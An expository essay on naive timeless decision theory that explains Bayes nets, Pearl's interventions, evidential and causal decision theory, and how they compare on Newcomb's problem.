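# Naive timeless decision theory and Bayes nets: modelling choices that someone has predicted

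## Bayes nets, interventions and expected utility

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choices. Some of its hardest cases involve choices that someone else has already predicted. For example, a lender predicts whether a borrower will repay and sets the terms of the loan accordingly. If the lender predicts well, the terms are correlated with the borrower's later choice, even though that choice comes too late to cause them. Theorists disagree about whether the borrower should consider this correlation when deciding whether to repay.

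Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), is one way to give it weight. The theory represents the agent's situation as a Bayes net, a graph of variables and the dependences between them, with a node for the output of the agent's own decision computation. In the simplest, "naive" version, the agent updates the net on everything it has observed, sets that node to each possible output in turn, and chooses the output with the best expected result. Most of these tools are older than TDT. The graphs and the operation of setting a variable come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the standard axioms for weighing uncertain results go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

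### A sidewalk in five variables

Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, introduces Bayes nets with a stretch of pavement. The season of the year ($X_1$) affects whether it rains ($X_2$) and whether the sprinkler is on ($X_3$). Rain and sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet ($X_4$), and wetness affects whether it is slippery ($X_5$). The graph has five arrows:

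- Season → Rain
- Season → Sprinkler
- Rain → Wet
- Sprinkler → Wet
- Wet → Slippery

The graph is directed, because every link is an arrow, and acyclic, because following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows directly into it, and its descendants are the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows. A Bayes net is such a graph together with a probability distribution for each variable given its parents.

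The arrows that are missing matter as much as those that are there. The chain rule of probability lets anyone write the joint probability of five variables as a product in which each factor depends on all the variables before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_5) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2|x_1)\,P(x_3|x_1,x_2)\,P(x_4|x_1,x_2,x_3)\,P(x_5|x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)$$

This is a tautology and holds of any five variables whatever. The sidewalk graph implies a shorter product, or factorisation, in which each variable depends on its parents alone:

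$$P(x_1,\dots,x_5) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2|x_1)\,P(x_3|x_1)\,P(x_4|x_2,x_3)\,P(x_5|x_4)$$

Yudkowsky counts the shorter product as a real hypothesis about sidewalks because observation could refute it. It also requires far fewer independent numbers. If the season has four possible values and every other variable has two, the shorter product needs 17, while an unrestricted joint distribution needs 63.

Yudkowsky supplies figures for one complete state of the sidewalk. The probability that it is summer is 25%. In summer the probability of no rain is 80%, and the probability that the sprinkler is on is 30%. With no rain and the sprinkler on, the pavement is damp with probability 99%, and damp pavement is treacherous with probability 80%. So the probability of a dry summer day with the sprinkler running and a damp, treacherous pavement is

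$$0.25 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.99 \times 0.8 \approx 0.048$$

or a little under 5%. Repeating the multiplication for every combination of values gives the whole joint distribution, and any conditional probability follows from that by adding and dividing.

### Screening off and the Markov condition

If you know that the pavement is wet, you learn nothing more about whether it is slippery from hearing that it is summer or that the sprinkler is on. Wetness *screens off* slipperiness from the season, the rain and the sprinkler. In general, a variable screens off A from B if, once you know its value, A carries no more information about B. The season also screens off the rain from the sprinkler. The two are correlated over the whole year only because both vary with the season.

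More information can also make independent variables dependent. For someone who knows the season, rain and the sprinkler are independent. If they then learn that the pavement is slippery, the two become dependent again, because if it has not rained, the sprinkler has probably been on. Learning about a common effect makes its causes dependent, even when the effect is indirect, as slipperiness is here.

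All these independences follow from the *Markov condition*, which requires each variable to be independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Yudkowsky gives an example of a graph that fails it. He rolls a die, writes down the result and sends sealed copies to two confederates, one in Outer Mongolia and one on Neptune. Each confederate rolls another die and adds it to the number in the envelope. A careless modeller might draw two separate pieces of graph, one with an arrow from the Mongolian die to the Mongolian sum and the other with an arrow from the Neptunian die to the Neptunian sum. Nothing connects the pieces, so the two sums are independent in the model, which gives a probability of 1/12 × 1/12, or 1 in 144, to a sum of 10 in Mongolia and a sum of 4 on Neptune. That combination is impossible, because a sum of 10 requires at least a 4 in the envelope, which makes the sum on Neptune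 at least 5.

We can fix the net by adding a node for the number in the envelope, with an arrow to each sum. Anyone who knows that number learns nothing about one sum from the other, so the Markov condition holds again.

Pearl has a second way of writing a net that shows what went wrong. Each variable is a function of its parents and an *error term*, which stands for all the influences the modeller has left out. For wetness the equation is $X_4 = f_4(X_2, X_3, u_4)$. The Markov condition requires the error terms to be independent of one another, and in the careless graph the same envelope was hiding in two of them. The philosopher Reuben Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, gives the rule for choosing variables that follows from this: the set must contain every common cause of any two of its members. If two things are correlated and neither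 causes the other, the graph needs a node that accounts for both. (TDT's node for a computation is a repair of this type.)

### Seeing a wet sidewalk and making one

Nothing so far determines which way the arrows should point. Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, illustrates this with the net Fire → Smoke. If we reverse the arrow and recompute the probabilities by Bayes's rule, the new net fits the same observations equally well. But putting out the fire stops the smoke, while clearing the smoke does nothing to the fire. In a *causal* Bayes net, the arrows also record this asymmetry, so acting on a variable can change its children but not its parents.

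Experiments reveal the asymmetry. Yudkowsky lists three explanations for why rain and wet pavements occur together: rain wets pavements, wet pavements cause rain, or pink rabbits from inside the hollow Earth cause both. Pouring water on the pavement doesn't bring rain, which rules out the second explanation. Seeding the clouds does wet the pavement, which rules out the third.

Pouring the water is an *intervention*. Pearl writes it $do(X_4 = \text{wet})$, and its effect on the net is simple. The intervention cuts the arrows into the manipulated variable, here Rain → Wet and Sprinkler → Wet, and deletes that variable's factor, $P(x_4|x_2,x_3)$, from the product:

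$$P(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_5 \mid do(X_4=\text{wet})) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2|x_1)\,P(x_3|x_1)\,P(x_5|X_4=\text{wet})$$

The intervention replaces the equation $X_4 = f_4(X_2,X_3,u_4)$ with $X_4 = \text{wet}$ and leaves the other four equations unchanged. Of the other variables, season, rain and sprinkler keep the probabilities they had before the intervention, and only the probability of slipperiness changes.

Seeing that the pavement is wet is different from making it wet, because an observation leaves every arrow in place and so gives evidence about the causes of what was observed. Take a summer day with the figures above, and suppose that rain always wets the pavement and that it stays dry without rain or the sprinkler. Before anyone looks, the probability of rain is 20% and the probability of a wet pavement is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.99, or about 0.44. The probability of rain therefore rises to 0.2/0.44,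 or about 46%, for someone who sees that the pavement is wet, but stays at 20% for someone who has just made it wet.

In this example seeing and doing agree about what lies downstream: a wet pavement is treacherous with probability 80% either way. They need not agree. Consider the sprinkler, and ask how likely the pavement is to be slippery when the sprinkler is on. The answers for an observer and for someone who has turned it on are, respectively,

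$$P(x_5 \mid X_3=\text{on}) = \sum_{x_1} P(x_5 \mid x_1, X_3=\text{on})\,P(x_1 \mid X_3=\text{on})$$

$$P(x_5 \mid do(X_3=\text{on})) = \sum_{x_1} P(x_5 \mid x_1, X_3=\text{on})\,P(x_1)$$

The two sums differ only in the last factor, the weight on each season. An observer should take into account that a running sprinkler suggests a dry season, and so less rain to wet the pavement. The person who turned the tap has learned nothing about the season by doing so and should use its ordinary probability. Pearl calls the route from sprinkler back to season, then down through rain to the pavement, a *back-door path*. The sprinkler's state can give information about the pavement along this path, but it has no causal influence along it, and an intervention closes the path.

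### Expected utility, and two ways to compute it

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Yudkowsky gives vanilla ice cream a utility of 5, chocolate 10 and no ice cream 0. A 30% chance of vanilla therefore has a higher expected utility (1.5) than a 10% chance of chocolate (1), and a 50% chance of chocolate (5) has a higher one than a 90% chance of vanilla (4.5).

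With ice cream the probabilities came with the options. An agent choosing an act has to work out for itself how probable each outcome would be if it acted that way, and "if it acted that way" has more than one reading. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write expected utility so as to leave the reading open:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{j} P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\, x)\; U(o_j)$$

Here $a$ is an act, the $o_j$ are the possible outcomes, $x$ is what the agent has observed, and the hooked arrow stands for "if I do $a$, then $o_j$". Rival decision theories can share this formula and differ only in how they interpret the arrow.

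*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) reads the arrow as ordinary conditioning. The agent treats its act as one more observation and asks what it would then expect:

$$EU_{\text{EDT}}(a) = \sum_{j} P(o_j \mid a,\, x)\; U(o_j)$$

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) reads it as an intervention on the act:

$$EU_{\text{CDT}}(a) = \sum_{j} P(o_j \mid do(a),\, x)\; U(o_j)$$

Each theory then recommends the act with the highest total. The only difference between their formulas is that one uses do(), which cuts the arrows into the act in the net. The theories can therefore disagree only where a back-door path leads from the act to something the agent cares about.

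Pearl thinks the evidential reading is plainly wrong. He complains in *Causation and Decision Theory* (2021) that if agents followed it, patients would stay away from the doctor to lower the probability that they are seriously ill, and people would tamper with barometers to reduce the chance of storms. The barometer example is weaker than it looks. A reading of "fair" is evidence of good weather, but pushing the needle is not, so an evidential theorist who conditions on the push gets the sensible answer without any surgery on the graph. The doctor example is harder to explain away, because going to the doctor does correlate with being ill.

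Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the dispute between the two camps comes down to this distinction, namely whether one conditions on an event or on an action to bring that event about. As Stern sets out their view, both camps could use the same rule, conditional expected utility, and still disagree about the factual question of whether an intervention takes place when somebody makes a decision.

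### What an intervention takes for granted

The answer is yes only if the decision works like an experimenter's intervention. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a trial in which the experimenters pay people in one group to take a drug. Outside the trial, people who worry about their health are more likely to take the drug, so taking it is evidence that someone is careful. Inside the trial, the payment determines who takes it and is unrelated to how careful anyone is. Stern states the general requirement that an intervention on an act must be a cause of the act from outside the graph, be able to fix the act's value, and be statistically independent of the act's other causes.

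A predictor is anyone who acts on a forecast of the agent's choice. Because that choice has not happened yet, the predictor can study only what the choice will come from, such as the agent's character, past behaviour or (for a program) source code. So the graph has one arrow from the agent's disposition to its act and another from the disposition to the forecast, which gives the act and the forecast a common cause, as with the rain and the sprinkler. CDT's intervention cuts the arrow to the act but leaves the arrow to the forecast, so the agent must use the same probability for the forecast whichever act it is considering. The 2009 LessWrong post *Decision theory* identifies the drawback: an agent that sets its own action node has to regard the act as uncorrelated with everything except the act's effects, and a forecast made yesterday is not one of them.

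That is an odd thing to believe about a good predictor. Stern considers the extreme case, where forecast and act match in every possible circumstance and not merely in every trial so far. He argues that no intervention is then possible, because an outside cause that changed only the act would sometimes make it differ from the forecast. A finite record of successes, however long, does not prove that the two match in every possible circumstance, and he allows that an agent may reasonably be unsure whether it is intervening. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, run into the same difficulty when they ask how to measure the probabilities that CDT needs. An experimenter could assign acts at random to agents facing the decision, but the predictor must be unable to foresee the assignment.

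Yudkowsky objects that this treats decisions as if they had no causes. Human decisions do have causes, and people forecast one another's decisions all the time, often easily. For example, a starving person in the desert will accept a glass of water and a steak. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and reply that cutting the arrow only isolates what the act will bring about, and implies nothing about where the act came from. On this view, no act can bring about a forecast that has already been made, so the agent should ignore the correlation between them, however strong it is. The dispute is sharpest in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put money in a box or left it empty based on what it expects the agent to do.

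## Two calculators: how timeless decision theory puts a computation in the graph

A timeless agent sets the output of the computation that leads to its act, whereas a causal agent sets the physical act itself. Anything else that depends on that output changes with it, including the forecast of a predictor who has worked through the same computation. Ordinary Bayes nets have no node for the output of a computation. Yudkowsky first argues for adding one using an example of two calculators, and only later applies the idea to decisions.

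For some time the theory circulated only in hints on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality. In July 2009 Yudkowsky posted a list of problems there that he could not solve with it. That summer Wei Dai, another member, doubted that the theory would be published soon, and proposed an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the beginning of updateless decision theory. Dai also asked why nobody had told him that TDT was mainly about *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about the result of a computation that one could in principle carry out. Yudkowsky answered on August 19 with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a list of ideas from which a well-prepared reader could rebuild the theory. The next day he posted *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009). News of the full-length paper reached the forum in *Open Thread September, Part 3* (2010).

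### One multiplication, two machines

Two calculators, far apart, are about to compute 678 × 987. An observer knows that the answer is either 669186 or 669168 and gives each a probability of 0.5.

Now suppose the observer has inspected both machines, down to the last transistor. In a graph that contains only physical things, the factory that built the calculators is a parent of each machine's internal state, which is the parent of that machine's display. Because the observer has seen both states, the Markov condition makes the displays independent, with the probabilities in the third column.

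| Display A | Display B | Physical graph | What the observer should believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 669186 | 669186 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 669186 | 669168 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 669168 | 669186 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 669168 | 669168 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Anyone who reads 669186 on one working calculator immediately expects to see it on another doing the same multiplication, but the physical graph gives even odds that the two will disagree. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* puts the calculators on Mars and Venus, where both compute 123 × 456. An observer who hears that the Martian screen shows 56,088 can be sure that the Venusian screen shows the same number before light has had time to travel between them.

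The mistake resembles the one with the sealed envelopes, where two dice totals looked independent because the modeller had left out the number they shared. Someone could have opened an envelope, but here both machines are already open, and the observer lacks no physical fact and has only not done the multiplication. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner with unlimited powers, who would deduce the displays from the circuits and have no uncertainty left. In Pearl's notation, the error terms of both displays include ignorance of the same product, so the error terms cannot be independent.

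Yudkowsky repairs the net as one would repair it for the envelopes, by adding the missing common parent. Let $F$ be the factory, $S_A$ and $S_B$ the internal states of the machines, $D_A$ and $D_B$ their displays, and $O$ the output of the computation 678 × 987. As structural equations, with $u$ for error terms, the repaired net is

$$F = u_F$$

$$S_A = f_A(F, u_A) \qquad S_B = f_B(F, u_B)$$

$$O = u_O, \qquad P(O = 669186) = P(O = 669168) = 0.5$$

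$$D_A = g(S_A, O) \qquad D_B = g(S_B, O)$$

The function $g$ returns the value of $O$ whenever the machine is sound and has the right sum keyed in. Once the observer has inspected both states, the probability that both screens show 669186 is

$$P(D_A = D_B = 669186 \mid S_A, S_B) = 0.5 \times 1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 \times 0 = 0.5$$

The two terms correspond to the two possible values of $O$. The displays are independent given $O$ and the two states, so the Markov condition holds again.

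It may seem odd to put a product in a causal graph, since no event makes 678 × 987 what it is. The defence in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* is that ignorance of the product behaves exactly like ignorance of an ordinary hidden cause. Suppose that calculators are slightly unreliable, and that of three machines two show one answer and the third another. People would treat the screens as evidence about the true result and side with the majority. If each machine independently shows the wrong one of our two candidates 1% of the time, Bayes's rule gives the majority answer a probability of

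$$\frac{0.99^2 \times 0.01}{0.99^2 \times 0.01 + 0.01^2 \times 0.99} = 0.99$$

which is the sum a doctor would do with three imperfect tests for one disease.

The product resembles an ordinary cause only up to a point, because experiments can confirm only part of what the arrows imply. An experimenter can paint a false number over one display and find that neither the product nor the other display changes, but can't change the product to see whether both displays change with it. The intervention $do(X_4 = \text{wet})$ has a plain meaning because someone can pour water on the pavement, but no comparable action gives meaning to $do(O = 669168)$.

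### The decision as an output

A deliberating agent is in much the same position as the person with the calculators. In the simplest case, the agent is a computer program that has read its own source code and knows its inputs, but does not yet know what it will do because it has not finished working that out. A predictor with a copy of the source code and a faster computer has already run the program to the end.

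The program's act and the predictor's forecast have a common physical ancestor, the source code. The program has observed it, which should have screened them off from each other, yet they remain correlated. By the reasoning that applied to the calculators, some common parent is still unobserved. Yudkowsky identifies it as the output of the agent's decision computation. This is the algorithm node, and the graph around it has four arrows:

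- Algorithm node → Agent's act
- Algorithm node → Predictor's forecast
- Agent's act → Payoff
- Predictor's forecast → Payoff

This picture implies that an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it implements, wherever anyone runs or simulates that computation. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives this rule as its one-sentence version of TDT.

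Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that this argument is circular, since altering the agent's choice might alter the forecast only because the modeller drew the graph that way. He replies that the facts of the story require such a graph. The choice and the forecast are correlated, neither influences the other, and the agent can inspect its own code beforehand, so any graph that obeys the Markov condition needs a node like this one. He invites critics to produce a different causal graph that fits the same facts.

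I think a critic can still object, because the calculators support only half of the theory. They show that a net needs a node for the shared output to describe the agent's beliefs correctly, but not that an agent should decide by *setting* that node. A causal decision theorist can draw the same graph, leave the algorithm node at whatever probability it has, and cut the arrow from it to the act. This treats a decision like paint on one calculator's display, which changes what that display shows but not the computation behind it. *Decision theory* accordingly counts TDT's proposal as one of three plausible ways for an agent to use Pearl's nets. TDT also requires the view that a decision is the result of a computation, rather than an interference with that result at one place. Yudkowsky holds this view. The abstract of his 2010 paper describes TDT as an extension of causal decision networks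 that represents the decision-maker as a computational process, on a par with the others in the graph.

### The naive recipe

With the node in place, naive TDT is a short procedure:

1. Draw a Bayes net of the situation. Include a node $O$ for the output of the agent's decision computation, with an arrow to everything that depends directly on that output.
2. Update the net on everything the agent has observed, $x$, including what it knows of its own program and inputs.
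3. For each possible output $a$, set $O = a$ and recompute the probabilities of everything downstream.
4. Work out the expected utility of each output from those probabilities.
5. Return the output with the highest expected utility.

Writing $P_x$ for the probabilities after step 2, the agent chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{j} P_x(o_j \mid do(O = a))\; U(o_j)$$

This is CDT's formula with $do(O = a)$ in place of $do(a)$. The small change can reverse a decision. Suppose a water company runs the same program at two pumping stations, with identical readings at both. Each open pump supplies 3 units of water, but if both open, the pipe they share bursts, which is as bad as losing 10 units. Both stations use the town's total as their utility. It is 3 if one pump opens, 0 if neither does, and 3 + 3 − 10 = −4 if both do.

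A causal controller sets only its own pump. If it assigns a 20% chance to the other pump opening, opening is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−4) = 1.6 and staying shut is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. It therefore opens its pump, the other controller does the same, and the pipe bursts. (If it predicted that the other controller would reason this way, it would raise the 20% and decide to stay shut, then expect the other to stay shut too and switch back to opening.) A timeless controller sets the output of the program that both controllers run. Two open pumps are worth −4 and two shut pumps are worth 0, so it keeps its pump shut.

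The original formula in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* has "this computation yields A" where the formula above has $O = a$. "This computation" is the one evaluating the formula, so the formula refers to itself, which isn't visible in the simpler notation above. The technique for doing this goes back to the logician Kurt Gödel. An agent that tried to predict its own output by running itself would have to run a copy that ran another copy, and so on without end. The agent avoids this regress by supposing an output and looking only at what follows from it.

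### Severing the past, or conditioning on it

People who explain TDT disagree about what happens in step 3. On one account, the agent severs its algorithm from the history of the universe and then tries out different outputs. On another, the agent severs nothing, because everything in the real world has causes. It instead conditions on the starting state of its program, which screens off the history that produced it, and treats the output as an unknown mathematical fact.

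Yudkowsky's own account from August 2009 uses both conditioning and surgery. His agent conditions on the initial state of the computation, so that outside influences provide no further information. It then surgically severs the output from that initial state inside the formula. These operations do different jobs, and an example shows what goes wrong when one is missing.

A robot must choose whether to drive fast or slowly. Half of all robots come from line A, where the brakes always work, and half from line B, where 40% of brakes are faulty. Driving fast is worth 10 with working brakes and −50 with faulty ones, and driving slowly is worth 2 either way. Each line installs its own driving program, and 90% of robots from line A choose to drive fast, compared with 10% from line B.

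| How the robot treats its own origin | Chance of faulty brakes, if it drives fast | Expected utility of driving fast |
|---|---|---|
| Severs its output from the past without reading its program | 20% | −2 |
| Reads its program and finds that it came from line A | 0% | 10 |
| Reads its program and finds that it came from line B | 40% | −14 |
| Cannot read its program, and conditions on choosing "fast" | 4% | 7.6 |

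A robot from line A that only severs its output from earlier history will move slowly because it assumes the factory-wide rate of brake failure, even though it could have learned from its own program that its brakes are sound. Conditioning on the starting state corrects this. Once the robot has read its program, severing the output from earlier history makes no further difference, because knowing the program already blocks that path.

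The last row of the table shows the kind of problem that evidential decision theorists have to worry about. The robot cannot tell which line built it, so it takes its own choice as a sign of good brakes and drives fast in either case. Severing would have kept the figure at 20% and led the robot to slow down. TDT may not have an official verdict here. Yudkowsky discusses an agent that cannot observe its own utility function, and says that such a case already falls outside the theory as he formulated it.

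Cutting the link between an agent's output and the calculation that produces it helps even an agent that knows its program perfectly. Gary Drescher, whose proposal for a "meta-circular" decision theory prompted Yudkowsky's post, gave the example of an agent that can take any of several numbered actions, where action *i* is worth exactly *i*. The agent works out that action 7 is worth 7, then considers action 6. "Suppose I choose 6," it reasons. "I always choose the best action, and I know of one worth 7, so action 6 must be worth at least 7." Each step is valid, but the conclusion contradicts the fact that action 6 is worth 6. If the agent actually saw itself choose 6, it would be right to infer that its calculation had ranked 6 highest. When it is only considering 6 as a hypothesis, it must not reason backwards from the output to the calculation, and the cut prevents this.

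The two descriptions therefore give the same answer if the agent already knows its starting state and its graph contains no logical facts above the algorithm node, such as which action is worth most. No open path then leads upwards from the node, so seeing it take a value has the same consequences as setting it. If the starting state is unknown, or the graph includes the reasoning behind the output, the descriptions can give different answers. Someone who says that nothing is severed then needs another rule to stop an agent drawing Drescher's inference, and any such rule will have the same effect as a cut.

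In Yudkowsky's account, the agent recomputes everything downstream of its output, even things whose actual value it has already seen. The bare recipe is vague on this point, which matters a good deal when the agent sees the prediction before it chooses.

### Options that could not have happened

A deterministic program with a given input has exactly one output. Suppose that the pumping program, fed today's readings, returns "shut". Then "the program returns 'open' on today's readings" is false in the same way as "678 × 987 = 669168". Neither statement could have been true, even if physics could perhaps have gone differently. Subtracting the true equation, 678 × 987 = 669186, from the false one gives 0 = −18, from which one can prove anything. So when an agent compares its options, all but one describe worlds that contain a contradiction.

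Yudkowsky does not think this does any harm, as long as the agent has not yet learned which option is possible. The observer of the calculators was in the same state, and sensibly gave probability 0.5 to each of two answers, one of which was impossible. Ruling out the impossible answer would have required already knowing the product. An agent's position is more peculiar, because its comparison of the options determines which of them is possible. It cannot exclude the impossible options beforehand without having already made its choice.

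Yudkowsky also reconciles choice with determinism this way. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* says that upbringing and education determine which person faces the decision, but what that person decides is still up to them. In the net, conditioning on the starting state represents the effect of upbringing and education, and setting the output represents the person's decision.

The defence depends heavily on the agent not knowing what it will return. An agent that has proved it will return "shut" gives "open" a probability of zero, so conditioning on "open" means dividing by zero. Setting the node avoids the division, because an intervention discards the node's old probability, but the agent then reasons about a world it knows is contradictory.

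Ignorance also doesn't determine what else would be true in the impossible world. If 678 × 987 were 669168, would 679 × 987 be different as well? Logic can't settle this, because a contradiction implies every answer. The net implies a definite answer only because the modeller chose which arrows leave the node. TDT's treatment of mathematics leaves open how an agent could find those arrows for itself.

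### The algorithm that the 2010 paper postpones

Yudkowsky's paper describes TDT's decision procedure in words but never states it formally. The agent evaluates expected utility conditional on the output of the computation it is running, and returns the best output. Yudkowsky puts off the formal version because he wants to add some steps related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of *ratifiability*, the requirement that a choice should still look best to someone who is sure of having made it. The closest thing to a formal version is the one-line formula from August 2009. The recipe above is "naive" partly because it uses that formula as written and leaves out the extra steps, whatever they would have been.

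Step 1 would have been the harder part to write down. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* concedes that TDT lacks a general way to draw the graph when one computation depends on another, when two are only loosely correlated, or when one reasons about another in the abstract without running it. Yudkowsky adds that working out the causal structure of the world is in general as hard as building a complete artificial intelligence. He still regards this as an improvement on earlier causal theories, because they took the whole set of counterfactuals as given.

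He also claimed in 2009 that the theory, with its graph set up correctly, gives winning answers to 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. The claim depends heavily on setting up the graph correctly, but that is fairly easy in a thought experiment, where we are told who predicted whom and how.

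## Newcomb's problem: a choice already predicted

Newcomb-like problems are named after a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person faces two boxes. The open box holds a thousand dollars, and the closed box holds either a million dollars or nothing. She may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast her choice and put the million in the closed box only if it expected her to one-box. She knows all of this and that the predictor has an excellent record, but she doesn't know the forecast. She plays once and wants as much money as possible.

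| Payoff in dollars | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the closed box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The lower figure in each column is larger by a thousand, which is the argument for taking both boxes. Yudkowsky illustrates this by removing the back of the closed box, so that a friend on the far side can see the contents but can't signal. Whether she sees a million or nothing, the friend will hope that the person choosing takes both boxes. If the person choosing could also look inside, it would be a different problem. The argument for taking one box is based on the results of earlier games. In Yudkowsky's version, the person has watched a thousand of them, and every one-boxer left with a million and every two-boxer with a thousand.

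### Five nodes, or two

A timeless agent can reuse the graph of the program and its predictor, with money as the payoff, and add the history of the universe as a parent of the algorithm node. The resulting graph has five nodes: history, algorithm, decision, predictor and money.

An agent that knows its own program can ignore the history, because the program screens it off. If the predictor never errs, the agent can shrink the net further. The decision and the forecast both repeat whatever the algorithm returns, so the modeller can merge them into the arrows on either side. Only two nodes remain:

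- Algorithm node → Money

The output "one box" leads to a million dollars, and the output "both boxes" leads to a thousand. The table's other two payoffs, nothing and 1,001,000, have probability zero, because they require the decision and the forecast to differ.

### The three verdicts

If the predictor is perfect, an agent who follows evidential decision theory takes one box. The agent conditions on the act, and the closed box is certainly full given one-boxing and certainly empty given two-boxing. The agent therefore expects a million from one-boxing and a thousand from two-boxing.

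Causal decision theory sets the decision alone. The forecast doesn't respond, so the closed box has the same probability $q$ of being full on either option:

$$EU_{\text{CDT}}(\text{one}) = q \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

$$EU_{\text{CDT}}(\text{both}) = q \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000$$

Taking both boxes is better by a thousand dollars whatever $q$ is. In Yudkowsky's version, the causal agent knows that the predictor has recognised it as a causal agent, so it sets $q$ to zero and chooses between a thousand dollars and nothing.

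Naive TDT sets the algorithm node, which changes both the decision and the forecast. The agent again compares a million for taking one box with a thousand for taking both, so it takes one box.

Now let the predictor be fallible, and suppose that its forecast matches the output with probability $p$, whichever output that is. For naive TDT the sums become

$$EU_{\text{TDT}}(\text{one}) = p \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

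$$EU_{\text{TDT}}(\text{both}) = (1-p) \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000$$

One-boxing is better when $2p \times 1{,}000{,}000$ exceeds 1,001,000, where $p$ is the predictor's accuracy. This requires $p$ to exceed 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. At 90% accuracy, taking one box has an expected value of 900,000, compared with 101,000 for taking both. The threshold depends on the sums in the boxes, and would rise to 0.55 if the large prize were only ten times the small one.

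EDT gives the same two formulas and the same threshold, but it defines $p$ as the probability of a correct forecast given the act, however the correlation arose. TDT includes only the part of the correlation that runs through the algorithm node. The two theories agree here because the net has no other route from forecast to choice once the agent knows its program.

### Does the graph decide the answer?

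In the two-node net the right choice is obvious, because nobody prefers a thousand dollars to a million. It may be too obvious, since drawing the net that way already settles the question. A causal decision theorist will say that the net isn't a fair picture of Newcomb's problem.

The complaint is correct about the two-node net. Merging the nodes doesn't change any probability an onlooker could observe, but it removes the decision node, which is where the causal theorist wants to intervene. The causal theorist can therefore specify the intervention "take both boxes while the algorithm returns 'one box'" in the five-node net but not in the two-node net.

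The five-node net is fairer, since both sides can accept its arrows and disagree only about what the agent sets. There are at least three candidates:

| What the agent sets | What responds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Its act | The money, but not the forecast | Both boxes |
| Its physical make-up, the circuitry between its senses and its acts | The act, and the forecast of any predictor who scanned that circuitry | One box |
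| The output of its computation | The act, and every forecast that depends on that output | One box |

An agent of the middle type, which sets its circuitry, reasons that if it had one-boxing circuitry, the scan would have shown this and the predictor would have filled the box. It chooses differently from a timeless agent when the predictor has never examined it. Suppose the predictor instead runs a published copy of the agent's program. The agent's own circuitry then has no effect on the forecast, so the middle type takes both boxes. A timeless agent takes only one, because the program returns the same output wherever it runs.

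The causal theorist has a reason to consider only the act, since that is all the agent controls once it stands in front of the boxes. Yudkowsky points out that a causal agent who could make an unbreakable resolution before the forecast would resolve to take one box, because the resolution would cause the predictor to put in the million. Once the contents were fixed, the same agent would wish it could take both. He regards this as a sign that the theory is flawed. A causal theorist can answer that the agent can affect different things at different times, and that it chooses correctly each time.

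Causal theorists still have to explain why they expect to go home with less money. Their usual defence is that the predictor pays people to be irrational, just as a rich eccentric could pay people to believe that the sky is green. The two cases differ because Newcomb's predictor pays for a choice, however the person arrived at it, rather than for a belief, and a decision theory is supposed to guide choices.

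### A causal theorist who takes one box

Spohn (2012) had been a convinced two-boxer since 1976, but he came to find that defence unbearable because complaining that the predictor rewards irrationality sounded self-pitying to him. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, he argues that causal decision theory itself recommends taking one box.

Spohn separates an action from the decision behind it. An ordinary decision graph has a node for the action, here picking up the boxes. He adds another for the decision, meaning the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. He calls the result a *reflexive* graph because the agent now considers what causes its own actions.

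He develops the idea with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers ten thousand dollars to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes some hours of misery but no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and the reward depends only on the scan. Someone who puts off deciding until noon has no reason to drink. But a firm decision made before midnight causes both a favourable scan and the drinking, and ten thousand dollars is worth a few bad hours. It is therefore rational to decide to drink, and then to drink without reconsidering. Every arrow in this graph is an ordinary causal one.

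Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the decision influences the forecast:

- Decision → Boxes taken
- Decision → Forecast

If the agent removes the decision node to get back to an ordinary graph, the boxes taken and the forecast are still correlated. Spohn's rules represent this correlation with an arrow from the action to the forecast. The arrow points backwards in time, but he treats it as the effect of a common cause that the smaller graph leaves out. The agent then maximises expected utility in the smaller graph in the normal causal way and takes one box.

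Ellery Eells had drawn a different reflexive graph in 1982, with an unknown earlier cause behind both the decision and the forecast. In his graph, an agent that is aware of its own beliefs, desires and intention learns nothing more about the forecast from its act, because its state of mind screens off the earlier cause. It therefore takes both boxes. Spohn and Eells disagree about a single arrow, the one into the forecast, which Spohn draws from the decision and Eells draws from the earlier cause.

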